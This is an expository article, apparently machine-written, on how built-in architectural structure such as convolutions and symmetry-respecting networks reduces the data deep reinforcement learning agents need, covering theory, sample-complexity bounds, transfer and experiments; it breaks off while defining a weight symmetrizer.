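# Architectural Priors and Sample Efficiency in Deep Reinforcement Learning: How Built-In Structure Saves Data and When It Transfers

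## How agents learn from reward and what it means to build in structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action. Such agents have beaten champions at Go and play dozens of Atari video games well, but they need an enormous amount of practice. Atari agents are usually trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. A person can learn the basics of most of these games in minutes.

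An agent is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance in few environment steps, where a step is one action and the environment's response. One way to reduce the number of steps is to build assumptions about the task into the network so that the agent does not have to learn them. One such assumption is that a mirrored scene calls for a mirrored action. Another is that a screen shows a handful of objects rather than 7,056 unrelated pixels. How useful an assumption is depends on how much data it saves and whether the trained agent still performs well when the task changes.

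### A grid, a policy and the Bellman equation

The standard description of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

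Take a grid of three by three cells with a goal in the top right-hand corner. The states are the cells and the actions are up, down, left and right; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Entering the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, every other move pays 0, and γ is 0.9. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each cell, for instance "go right until the wall, then up". The Q-function of a policy gives, for each pair of cell and action, the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, write in essentially this form:

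$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here s and a are the present state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the 𝔼 averages over chance. The value of a move is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best move from wherever it leads. Stepping into the goal is worth 1. Stepping into a cell beside the goal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and so on backwards. The best move in each cell has these values:

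| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 | 1.00 | goal |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bottom | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

An agent that knows the correct Q-values can act perfectly by taking the highest-valued move in each cell, but it first has to learn those values. The classical method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for each cell and action, here 32 entries, and after each move shifts the entry for that move towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In this example, all entries start at zero and each update overwrites the old entry. On the first walk from the bottom left to the goal, only the entry for the last of the four moves changes. A second walk along the same route sets the entry for the move before it to 0.9. The first move gets its correct value only on the fourth walk, when 28 of the 32 entries are still zero.

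The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal, so "up" in one cell is always worth exactly as much as "right" in the mirror-image cell. Sixteen numbers would therefore be enough to determine all 32. But the table doesn't encode this symmetry, so the agent must learn both halves separately.

This is slow on nine cells and impractical on a video game, where an agent rarely sees the same screen twice. The deep Q-network (DQN) of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) therefore replaced the table with a neural network. It takes the last four screens, reduced to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Because the same weights serve every input, each correction also changes the estimates for screens the agent has never seen. Which estimates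 change, and whether the changes help, depends on how the network is built.

### The convolution as an assumption

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as something that lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. Every learner has some inductive biases, because many solutions fit any finite set of observations equally well. An architectural prior is an inductive bias built into the network's structure through weights that several parts share, fixed or missing connections, or modules with a dedicated job. The paper describes inductive biases as reducing the data a learner needs by making it less flexible, but a bias that does not match the task rules out good solutions.

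The most familiar architectural prior is the convolution, which DQN already used. The network's first layer has 16 filters, each with an 8 × 8 block of weights for each of the four input frames, or 256 weights in all. Each filter slides across the image four pixels at a time and computes one number at each of 20 × 20 = 400 positions. The layer thus turns 28,224 inputs into 6,400 outputs using 4,096 weights, not counting 16 bias terms. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so it would need 28,224 × 6,400 weights, about 181 million, or 44,100 times as many. Restricting each output to 256 neighbouring inputs cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 110, and reusing each filter at all 400 positions cuts it by a further factor of 400.

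Each saving depends on an assumption about the world. For reinforcement learning, *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) describes these as locality, meaning that things close together are more likely to affect one another, and translation equivariance, meaning that how two things interact depends on their relative position, wherever they are on the map. An equivariant output changes along with the input, while an invariant output stays the same. Convolution is equivariant, so if the ball moves four pixels to the right, the filter's response moves one place to the right. Not all sources keep the two terms distinct. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, calls convolutional networks shift-invariant.

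Atari games mostly fit these assumptions. A ball in Breakout looks the same anywhere on the screen, but at the bottom the player loses a life, and at the top the ball knocks out bricks. DQN can treat these positions differently because a fully connected layer, with separate weights for every position, follows the convolutions. The prior therefore applies to detecting the ball but not to choosing an action.

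A fully connected network makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows this with an example. If the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way, so that each picture looks like static, and the network is trained again, it reaches the same accuracy as before.

Having fewer weights does not fully explain why convolutional networks need less data. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting most weights to zero and making the rest equal, but training needs more examples to find that solution. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved this for a classification task whose inputs are lists of d numbers. A convolutional network can learn the task from a fixed number of examples,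 however large d is, while a fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs a number that grows at least as fast as d². The proof uses the fact that rotating all the training and test data together leaves the fully connected network's predictions unchanged, so training starts with no preference for the directions that matter. For Adam, a popular training method without that rotational property, they proved a smaller gap, of order d, on another task. These theorems cover learning from labelled examples, not reinforcement learning, where an agent gathers its own data and bad early choices can leave it with uninformative data.

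### Other ways to add knowledge

Designers can give an agent knowledge through its architecture, training data, initial weights or reward. Suppose a game is the same when mirrored left to right. A designer can tie the network's weights so that mirrored screens always produce mirrored actions, which makes the symmetry exact before training begins. Data augmentation instead adds mirrored copies of the agent's experience to the training data, and the network learns the symmetry approximately, to a degree that depends on training. Pretraining starts the agent from weights already trained on another task or dataset. This can save many steps on the new task, but the step count leaves out the earlier data. Reward design adds extra rewards, such as one for each move towards the goal in the grid, so that credit no longer has to spread back one cell per episode. It also changes what the agent is optimising,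 and a poorly chosen bonus can make the wrong policy earn the most reward.

*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) classifies the literature by what kind of structure a method assumes and where the method builds it in. The structure may be a single hidden summary of the situation (latent), several separate variables (factored), variables together with the relations among them (relational), or subproblems that each get their own solution (modular). The paper identifies seven patterns for where methods build in structure and illustrates them with an agent that drives a taxi.

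| Pattern | What the designer changes | In the taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The description of states or actions | Keep only the taxi's cell, the destination and whether a passenger is aboard |
| Augmentation | The inputs to the policy | Add the time of day |
| Auxiliary optimisation | The training objective or reward | Pay an empty taxi to stay where passengers are common |
| Auxiliary model | The source of experience | Learn a traffic model and plan routes with it |
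| Portfolio | The store of reusable solutions | Keep separate policies for parts of the city |
| Environment generation | The training tasks | Begin with an empty grid, add traffic later |
| Explicitly designed | The network architecture | Run convolutional layers over the city map |

Architectural priors belong in the last row. In this scheme, "augmentation" means extra inputs, not mirrored images. Mohan and colleagues warn that explicit designs need a good deal of manual tuning and have to be tested to see whether they transfer to other tasks.

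Researchers have tried at least six families of architectural prior:

- Symmetric networks tie weights so that a reflected or rotated state leads to a correspondingly reflected or rotated action.
- Relational networks compare the items in a scene with one another, usually through self-attention, in which each item weighs all the others and gathers information from them.
- Object-centric networks split the picture into objects with properties before anything else happens.
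- Planning modules place a small look-ahead computation inside the network.
- Body-based controllers copy the layout of the limbs or nerves that they drive.
- Simplicity-favouring designs use normalisation and shortcut connections to make smooth, simple functions easier to reach than intricate ones.

### Measuring the saving

A learning curve plots score against environment steps. One measure of efficiency is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a chosen score, so an agent that is "three times as efficient" as another needs a third as many steps. This comparison can change a lot with the chosen score, and it can't be made if an agent never reaches that score. Another measure is the score after a fixed number of steps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses a compromise, the area under the whole curve, alongside final scores.

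The best-known fixed-budget test is Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Since it repeats each action for four frames, that makes 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play, a five-hundredth of the customary budget. Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores:

$$\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

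A normalised score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human reference player. BBF, the large-network agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), scores 370.6 in Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so its normalised score is 12.8. In Alien, its normalised score is only 0.14. The highest possible normalised score also differs between games. A perfect 21–0 win at Pong gives only 1.18, based on the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

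A plain average over such numbers depends mostly on a few games. Breakout alone supplies 0.49 of BBF's mean of 2.25. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the new agent has a higher IQM than BBF (1.070 to 1.045) but a lower mean (1.80 to 2.25).

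Results also depend on luck, because training involves random starting weights and random exploration. Researchers therefore repeat it with several random seeds, typically three to ten. To test whether so few runs are enough, Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known agents 100 times each on Atari 100k. For one of them, SPR, the expected median score with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. Estimating a median reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs. The IQM needs far fewer, but it should still be reported with a confidence interval, which they compute by repeatedly resampling each game's runs at random and recording how much the result varies. A gain of a few hundredths from five seeds, reported without an interval, is weak evidence that a prior helps.

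Sample efficiency measures how many environment steps an agent needs, not how much computation it uses. Feigenbaum and colleagues reran BBF with two network updates per step instead of the eight used for its best results, and got an IQM of 0.84. An ensemble of five such networks reached 0.96 with the same number of steps but about eight times the computation. A single network widened to a similar total size scored 0.72. A fair test of an architectural prior should therefore hold network size and updates per step fixed, or report them.

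### Measuring transfer

Transfer refers to how well an agent trained on one task does on a variant of it with, say, new colours, a new layout or changed rules. If the agent is allowed to keep learning on the variant, it may start at a higher level than an agent trained from scratch, reach a given threshold faster, or finish at a higher level. An agent can gain one of these advantages without the others. For example, a head start often disappears after a few thousand steps. What the agent learned on the first task can also slow it down on the variant.

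In zero-shot transfer, an agent is scored on a variant of its original task without further training. Mohan and colleagues measure transfer by the gap between this score and the score on the original task. Both scores should be reported with the gap, since an agent that does equally badly on both tasks has a gap of zero. When games have several variants each, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) averages within each game before taking the interquartile mean (IQM), so that a game with many variants does not outweigh the others.

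If the goal in the three-by-three grid moves to the top left corner, the policy "go right until the wall, then up" gets no reward from the bottom left. An agent that retrains from its old table starts with values that favour moving toward the old goal. But if the input also marks where the goal is, and the network has left-right mirror symmetry built in, a network that had solved the old grid from every cell can solve the new one with no further training, because the two grids are mirror images. The same prior would not help if the goal had moved to the centre.

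## What theory says about how structure reduces data

The three-by-three grid has 32 cell-action pairs but only 16 values to learn, because it is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal. The same reasoning applies to any task with a symmetry and leads to bounds on how many episodes a learner can save. Other theorems cover tasks made of loosely connected parts, and representations that transfer between tasks. Nearly all of these results depend on conditions that real tasks only partly meet.

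### Why a symmetric task has a symmetric solution

A symmetry of an MDP is a reversible transformation of its states and actions that leaves the rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. For example, reflecting the grid about its diagonal swaps each cell with its mirror image, "up" with "right", and "down" with "left". Symmetries form a group, which is a set of reversible transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in turn. The grid's group has two members, "do nothing" and "reflect". The quarter turns of a square board form a group of four.

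Write gs and ga for the state and action that a group member g produces from s and a. The MDP is group-invariant if, for every g,

$$r(gs,ga)=r(s,a),\qquad p(gs'\mid gs,ga)=p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The best Q-function then has the same symmetry. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, sketch a proof that they take from earlier work by Wang, Walters and Platt. It starts from the Bellman equation for the transformed pair:

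$$Q^*(gs,ga)=r(gs,ga)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(gs'\mid gs,ga)\max_{a'}Q^*(gs',ga')$$

The sum can run over gs′ and the maximum over ga′ because g only shuffles the states and actions. By invariance, the reward and the probabilities equal those of the original pair, so

$$Q^*(gs,ga)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(gs',ga')$$

Let F(s,a) stand for Q\*(gs,ga). The last line is then the ordinary Bellman equation with F in place of Q\*. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so F and Q\* are the same function. The best Q-function is therefore invariant, meaning Q\*(gs,ga) = Q\*(s,a). If a is the best action in s, then ga is the best action in gs, so the best policy is equivariant.

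When actions tie, an optimal policy need not be equivariant. In the bottom left corner of the grid, "up" and "right" both have a value of 0.73. Reflection leaves the corner in place and swaps the two actions, so a policy that always goes up from there is optimal but not equivariant. The set of best actions is still equivariant, and so is a policy that picks each of the two half the time. A policy network with the symmetry built in exactly has to give the two actions equal probability.

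### Orbits and the smaller task

An orbit is a set of all the states, or all the state-action pairs, that the group maps to one another. The grid's 32 state-action pairs form 16 orbits of two pairs each. Merging each orbit into a single item gives a smaller task, called the quotient MDP.

The quotient is a special case of an MDP homomorphism, a map from one MDP onto another that preserves everything relevant to choosing actions. As van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define it, the map sends each state s to an abstract state s̄ and each action a to an abstract action ā. Where an action goes depends on the state, since "up" in one cell corresponds to "right" in another. Two conditions must hold:

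$$\bar r(\bar s,\bar a)=r(s,a),\qquad \bar p(\bar s'\mid\bar s,\bar a)=\sum_{u\,:\,\bar u=\bar s'}p(u\mid s,a)$$

The map from original states to abstract states must preserve rewards, and the chance of reaching an abstract state must equal the total chance of reaching the original states that map to it. Every group symmetry gives such a map, but so do other simplifications, such as merging screens that differ only in a decorative background.

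A homomorphism preserves the best Q-values, so an agent can solve the smaller task and translate the policy back, which is called lifting. Where several original actions correspond to one abstract action, van der Pol and colleagues split its probability evenly among them, which produces the half-and-half choice in the corner of the grid. In *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to continuous states and actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints, and proved that the best values are preserved there too. An equivariant network gets the same benefit without constructing the quotient, because its tied weights give matching outputs across each orbit.

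### How many episodes a symmetry can save

To turn a smaller task into a saving in data, Mazouz and colleagues start from a result by Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. It counts the episodes in which a learner's policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm keeps, for every state-action pair, a range of transition probabilities that fit the data so far, and plans as if the most favourable ones were true. This drives it to try whatever it has not yet pinned down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such episodes is at most

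$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2\,C\,|S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of next states that any one action can lead to. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. They also proved a lower bound of the same form without C, which no algorithm can beat on the hardest tasks of a given size. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

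Mazouz and colleagues substitute the sizes of the quotient MDP into these formulas. Their upper bound is the original one divided by a product of three orbit sizes, for states, actions and next states, and their lower bound is the original divided by the first two:

$$\text{upper: }\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2\,C\,|S|\,|A|}{|\mathcal G_S|\,|\mathcal G_A|\,|\mathcal G_C|\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\qquad \text{lower: }\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^2\,|S|\,|A|}{|\mathcal G_S|\,|\mathcal G_A|\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta+c}\right)$$

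where c is a positive constant. In their illustration, the product C|S||A| falls from 64 to 8.

The product overstates the reduction when one symmetry acts on states and actions together. In cart-pole, a standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Mirroring the scene reverses both the pole's lean and the direction of the push. State orbits and the action orbit each have two members, so the formula gives a fourfold reduction in state-action pairs. But if s is a state with the pole leaning right and s̃ is its mirror image, then, as van der Pol and colleagues point out, (s, left) matches (s̃, right), and (s, right) matches (s̃, left). The four pairs therefore form two orbits, one for pushing towards the lean and one for pushing away from it, and the reduction is only twofold. The two orbits can't be merged because their pushes have opposite effects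 on the pole's balance.

The true reduction is by a factor of two, the size of the group. No symmetry group can reduce the number of state-action pairs by a factor larger than its size, because an orbit can't have more members than the group has transformations. Multiplying the state and action factors counts the same reflection twice. A smaller problem is that the formula assumes all orbits are equally large. In the grid, the eight non-goal cells form five orbits, because two of them lie on the diagonal and map to themselves, and the four actions form two. Multiplying these gives 10 abstract pairs, but the correct number is 16. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an even smaller example, with three states and two actions. One symmetry swaps the outer states and the two actions, which reduces the six pairs to three.

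The factor for next states applies only if a single action can lead to several states that are mirror images of one another. In cart-pole, each push leads to only one next state, so there are no mirrored next states to merge.

Mazouz and colleagues' corollary for a ring of cells avoids these problems. Rotating the ring changes the states but not the actions ("one step clockwise") or the number of possible next states, so the bound shrinks by a factor of exactly the number of rotations. They plot a ring with 100,000 states and 100,000 rotations, where the potential saving is five orders of magnitude. This case is extreme because all the states merge into one.

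Even with the correct factor, the theorems don't prove that an ordinary agent needs that many times more episodes on a particular symmetric task. Dann and Brunskill's lower bound concerns the hardest tasks of a given size, which may not be symmetric. The bounds also describe a learner that keeps separate statistics for every state-action pair, whereas a neural network already shares what it learns between states.

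Mazouz and colleagues also have a version for continuous tasks. It replaces the number of states with the number of small patches needed to cover the state space after merging, and again multiplies separate savings for states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) derives bounds for a different kind of learner, which estimates values using a similarity measure that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

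### The ring and the Rubik's cube

The ring experiment uses a small game in which about 70% of the cells hold mines, one goal cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the agent moves one or two cells in either direction. Mazouz and colleagues trained two DQN agents with identical networks. For one agent, the environment rotated every new ring so that the goal was always in the same place. The symmetry came from preparing the input, not from the network. The table gives the mean number of steps to convergence over ten seeds.

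| Cells in ring | Plain agent | Agent with rotated ring | Measured ratio | Ratio in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280.5 | 290.1 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 10 | 484.5 | 405.1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,444.1 | 617.1 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 30 | 3,016.3 | 997.0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 35 | 6,206.6 | 1,350.9 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 40 | 177,334.3 | 2,157.4 | 82 | 40 |

The gain grows with the size of the ring, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't match the bound. There is no gain at 5 cells, and at 35 cells it is about an eighth of the predicted factor, probably because the plain network already generalises between similar rings. At 40 cells the ratio jumps to 82, twice the prediction. Between 35 and 40 cells, the amount of data the plain agent needs rises 29-fold, while the amount the other agent needs rises only 1.6-fold. At 50 cells the plain agent doesn't reach the required performance within its training budget. The ratio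 of 82 therefore mostly reflects how close the plain agent is to failing, and the ratios from 10 to 35 cells are a better guide to how much data the symmetry saves.

For the Rubik's cube, the symmetry group consists of the 24 ways to turn the whole cube in space. One symmetric agent replaced each scrambled cube with a standard choice among its 24 rotated copies. Another used an equivariant network of van der Pol and colleagues' design. These are the shares of scrambles solved, again over ten seeds, with standard errors:

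| Cube | Plain agent | Standardised input | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| 3 × 3 | 98.7 ± 1.5% | 99.3 ± 1.2% | 99.0 ± 1.7% |
| 4 × 4 | 61.7 ± 4.0% | 97.0 ± 3.0% | 95.0 ± 2.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 42.7 ± 4.5% | 83.7 ± 4.5% | 81.0 ± 2.6% |

The group has 24 members at every cube size, so a larger symmetry can't explain the widening gap. The plain agent probably has enough data for the small cubes but too little for the large ones. The two symmetric agents are within the margin of error of each other at every size, so in this task it mattered little whether the knowledge went into the network or the input. The table gives success rates but no episode counts, so we can't use it to test the predicted factor.

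The remaining experiments have the same limitation. On a three-dimensional version of the ring game, the final reward was 16.96 with the symmetry and −67.38 without it. In two simulated robot tasks, stacking blocks and assembling nuts, the symmetric agent also earned more reward throughout training. But the robot policies began from weights trained on demonstrations, and the step counts don't include those demonstrations.

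### The price of a wrong symmetry

A symmetry that holds almost everywhere can still mislead an agent that assumes it everywhere. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, measure the damage by comparing the true task with a symmetrised one, in which they average the rewards and transition probabilities over each orbit. Let ε_R be the difference in reward for a given pair, and ε_P the share of the next-state probability that the averaging misplaces. One application of the Bellman equation with the averaged task in place of the true one then produces an error of at most

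$$\delta(s,a)=\epsilon_R(s,a)+2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P(s,a)$$

where V_max is the largest possible value, equal to the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

This error accumulates, because each Q-value depends on the Q-values of later states. Let D be the largest gap between the best Q-values of the two tasks. Applying the Bellman equation shrinks an existing gap to at most γD, and using the wrong task adds at most the largest δ. So D ≤ γD + δ, and rearranging gives

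$$D\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.1 allows a value error of 10. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −100 and 100, so an error of 10 is substantial. Errors in the transitions are worse. If the symmetry misplaces 1% of the next-state probability, δ can reach 1.98 and the value error 198, which is almost the whole range, so the bound guarantees practically nothing.

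These are worst cases, and actual errors can be far smaller. Suppose that a puddle in the top middle cell of the three-by-three grid reduces the reward for entering that cell by 0.2. The symmetrised task instead reduces the reward by 0.1 for entering either that cell or its mirror image. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a value error of 1, but the largest error in this grid is 0.1. There is still an error far from the puddle, in the bottom left corner, where the optimal value is 0.73 but the symmetrised task gives 0.65. In the top left corner, an agent following the averaged values would walk through the puddle, although going round it is slightly better.

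Chang and colleagues found the same spread of errors in a 15 × 15 grid with fixed obstacles. The agent's input contained only its own position and the goal's, so rotating both by 90 degrees left the obstacles where they were. Errors were largest around the obstacles that no longer lined up after the rotation, and shrank gradually across open cells. With no obstacles, a strictly equivariant DQN learned as fast as any agent in the comparison. As the number of obstacles rose towards 40, its performance fell faster than that of agents without the symmetry or with a looser form of it. Their remedy uses the symmetry only where it appears to hold.

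Whether a symmetry holds also depends on what the agent observes. If the input included the obstacles, rotating the whole scene would rotate them too, and the symmetry would be exact. But it would save little data if the agent only ever faced one layout. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) gives a similar bound for road layouts that are only roughly symmetric under rotation, and uses experiments to find the actual loss.

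### Tasks made of loosely connected parts

Many tasks have no useful symmetry but consist of parts that affect one another only locally. A factored MDP describes the state as a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it from one moment to the next.

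A line of ten machines with four possible conditions each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and a learner without further knowledge has to estimate what follows each of them. But if a machine's next condition depends only on its own present condition and those of its two neighbours, there are 4³ = 64 cases per machine, or at most 640 for the whole line (leaving the agent's actions aside). If the machines are also identical, the same 64 cases apply to all those with two neighbours. A convolution similarly saves weights by computing each output from nearby inputs only and by using the same weights at every position.

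Osband and Van Roy state the saving in terms of regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. For any algorithm meant to handle every MDP, some tasks force a regret of order √(|S||A|T) after T steps. For a simple factored MDP with m parts of K conditions each, their two algorithms keep it to about

$$\tau\,m\sqrt{J\,K\,T}$$

where τ is the length of an episode and J is the number of cases per part. In the production line, JK is 256, against more than a million for |S|.

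Both algorithms require advance knowledge of which parts influence which. The theorem also covers only data, not computation, and finding the best policy for a factored MDP can take exponentially long even when all the probabilities are known. A network that processes objects and their interactions relies on a related assumption, but usually has to learn which interactions matter.

### Why a good representation may not be enough

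In the results so far, structure saves data by shrinking the task itself. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can still need a very large amount of data if it has only a good representation, meaning a short list of features from which a simple formula can predict the Q-values.

Their example is a binary tree. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each level, and gets a reward of 1 at just one state in the last level and 0 everywhere else. A tree with 30 levels has 2²⁹ (about 537 million) endpoints, and the agent can do little except try them.

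Du and colleagues then give the agent features that look excellent. Each state gets a list of d numbers, a vector, chosen so that the vectors of different states are almost at right angles. At each level only one state leads to the reward. Using that state's own vector as the weights of a linear formula gives a prediction near 1 for that state and near 0 for all the others. The error δ can be small even though d grows only in proportion to the depth of the tree. Yet any algorithm that finds a reasonably good policy with 90% probability still needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

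$$\min\{|S|,\,2^H,\,\exp(d\delta^2/16)\}$$

The features guarantee that good weights exist, but the agent can't choose them without already knowing which state leads to the reward. Visiting other states doesn't help, because the small prediction errors hide all information about where the reward is. The result holds even if the agent knows the tree's full layout. It also holds for neural networks in general, since they can represent every linear formula.

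The tree is also highly symmetric. Swapping any two equally deep branches that don't contain the reward changes nothing, and a quotient based on such swaps would be tiny. But a designer can't build that symmetry into a network without knowing where the reward is.

The difficulty disappears under stronger conditions. If the features predict the best Q-values exactly and the task involves no chance, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Du and colleagues proved that exact features for the policy are not enough, because an agent can need exponentially many episodes even when a linear function of the features picks the best action in every state with a clear margin. An agent that can watch an expert avoids this problem because it can copy the expert's choices instead of searching for the reward. Lattimore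 and Szepesvári later showed that learning is also efficient if the features approximate every policy's Q-values closely enough and the agent can restart a simulator from any state.

### When a learned representation carries over

An agent can also learn its features on earlier tasks. Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when features from several source tasks, frozen after pretraining, let an agent learn a new target task quickly. They assume that transition probabilities have the form

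$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\mu(s')\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

where φ lists d features of the present state and action, and μ gives the weights for each next state. Their guarantee depends on these conditions:

- All tasks share the same φ, and only μ differs between them.
- For each next state, the target's μ is a weighted sum of the source tasks' μ. Whatever can happen in the target after a given state and action must therefore be possible after the same state and action in some source task.
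- In each source task, some policy explores every direction of the feature space.
- The network is flexible enough to represent the true features.
- During pretraining the agent has generative access, meaning a simulator that it can set to any state and action.

The agent's regret on the target then grows as ᾱH²d^1.5√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor ᾱ measures how heavily the target relies on events that are rare in the source tasks. Without ᾱ, this rate matches an earlier guarantee for the same learning algorithm when it is given the true features from the start. The rate does not depend on the number of raw states. However, the bound on the data needed for pretraining grows with the seventh power of the episode length, among other factors.

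The simulator is needed to keep the learned features consistent across source tasks. Suppose several source tasks use the same building with differently coloured walls. An agent that explores each one separately can learn consistent labels for the rooms within each colour, but the labels may not match between colours. "Room 1" in the red building may be "room 2" in the blue one. If the target mixes red and blue walls, the features confuse the two rooms. Agarwal, Song and colleagues proved that without the simulator this failure can occur with probability at least one half, even if all the tasks have identical underlying dynamics. Their method avoids it by taking states reached in one task and continuing from them in another task's simulator. Ordinary interaction with each task is enough if every raw state is reachable in every source task, but they consider this condition too strong for most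 practical problems.

They tested the theory on a combination lock, a task in which the agent must find the right action at each of 25 steps to earn the reward at the end. The table shows the number of episodes needed to solve the target, averaged over five seeds.

| Source of the features | Same raw states in all source tasks | No raw states in common |
|---|---|---|
| One source task | not solved | not solved |
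| Several tasks, ordinary play | 8,006 | not solved |
| Several tasks, simulator | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features, given in advance | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| None (learning from scratch) | 181,450 | 85,000 |

With the simulator, pretraining cut the episodes needed on the target task by factors of about 23 and 11 and came within 11% of an agent with the true features. The larger factor is uncertain because the runs from scratch had a standard deviation of 147,600 episodes. Neither factor includes the episodes spent on the source tasks. Features from a single source task failed in both settings. Two hidden states can behave identically in one task, so a network trained only on that task may merge them. The agent then can't tell them apart in a target task where they require different actions.

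## Experiments with networks that respect symmetry

The sample bounds may overstate how much data a built-in symmetry saves a neural network, so only experiments can show the actual saving. In most of the experiments below, the designer restricts each layer's weights so that training cannot break the symmetry.

### Tying the weights of a layer

Take a very small policy network for cart-pole. Its only input is θ, the angle of the pole, which is positive when the pole leans right and negative when it leans left. The network computes a score for each push and prefers the higher one:

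$$\text{left}=a\theta+b,\qquad \text{right}=c\theta+d$$

Mirroring the scene turns θ into −θ and swaps the left and right pushes, so the score for left at −θ must equal the score for right at θ. Then −aθ + b = cθ + d for every θ, so c = −a and d = b, which leaves the layer with two free weights instead of four.

Suppose the weights start at a = −1, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. With the pole leaning right at θ = 0.1, left scores −0.1 and right scores 1.3, so the agent correctly pushes the cart under the pole. At θ = −0.1 the scores are 0.1 and 0.7. The agent pushes right again, although the pole now leans left. Averaging the weights with their mirrored version repairs this:

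$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0.5\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are now 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right at θ = 0.1, and the other way round at θ = −0.1.

Van der Pol and colleagues call this averaging step the symmetrizer. For a group G and a weight matrix W, it is

$$S(W)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K_g^{-1}\,W\,L_g$$

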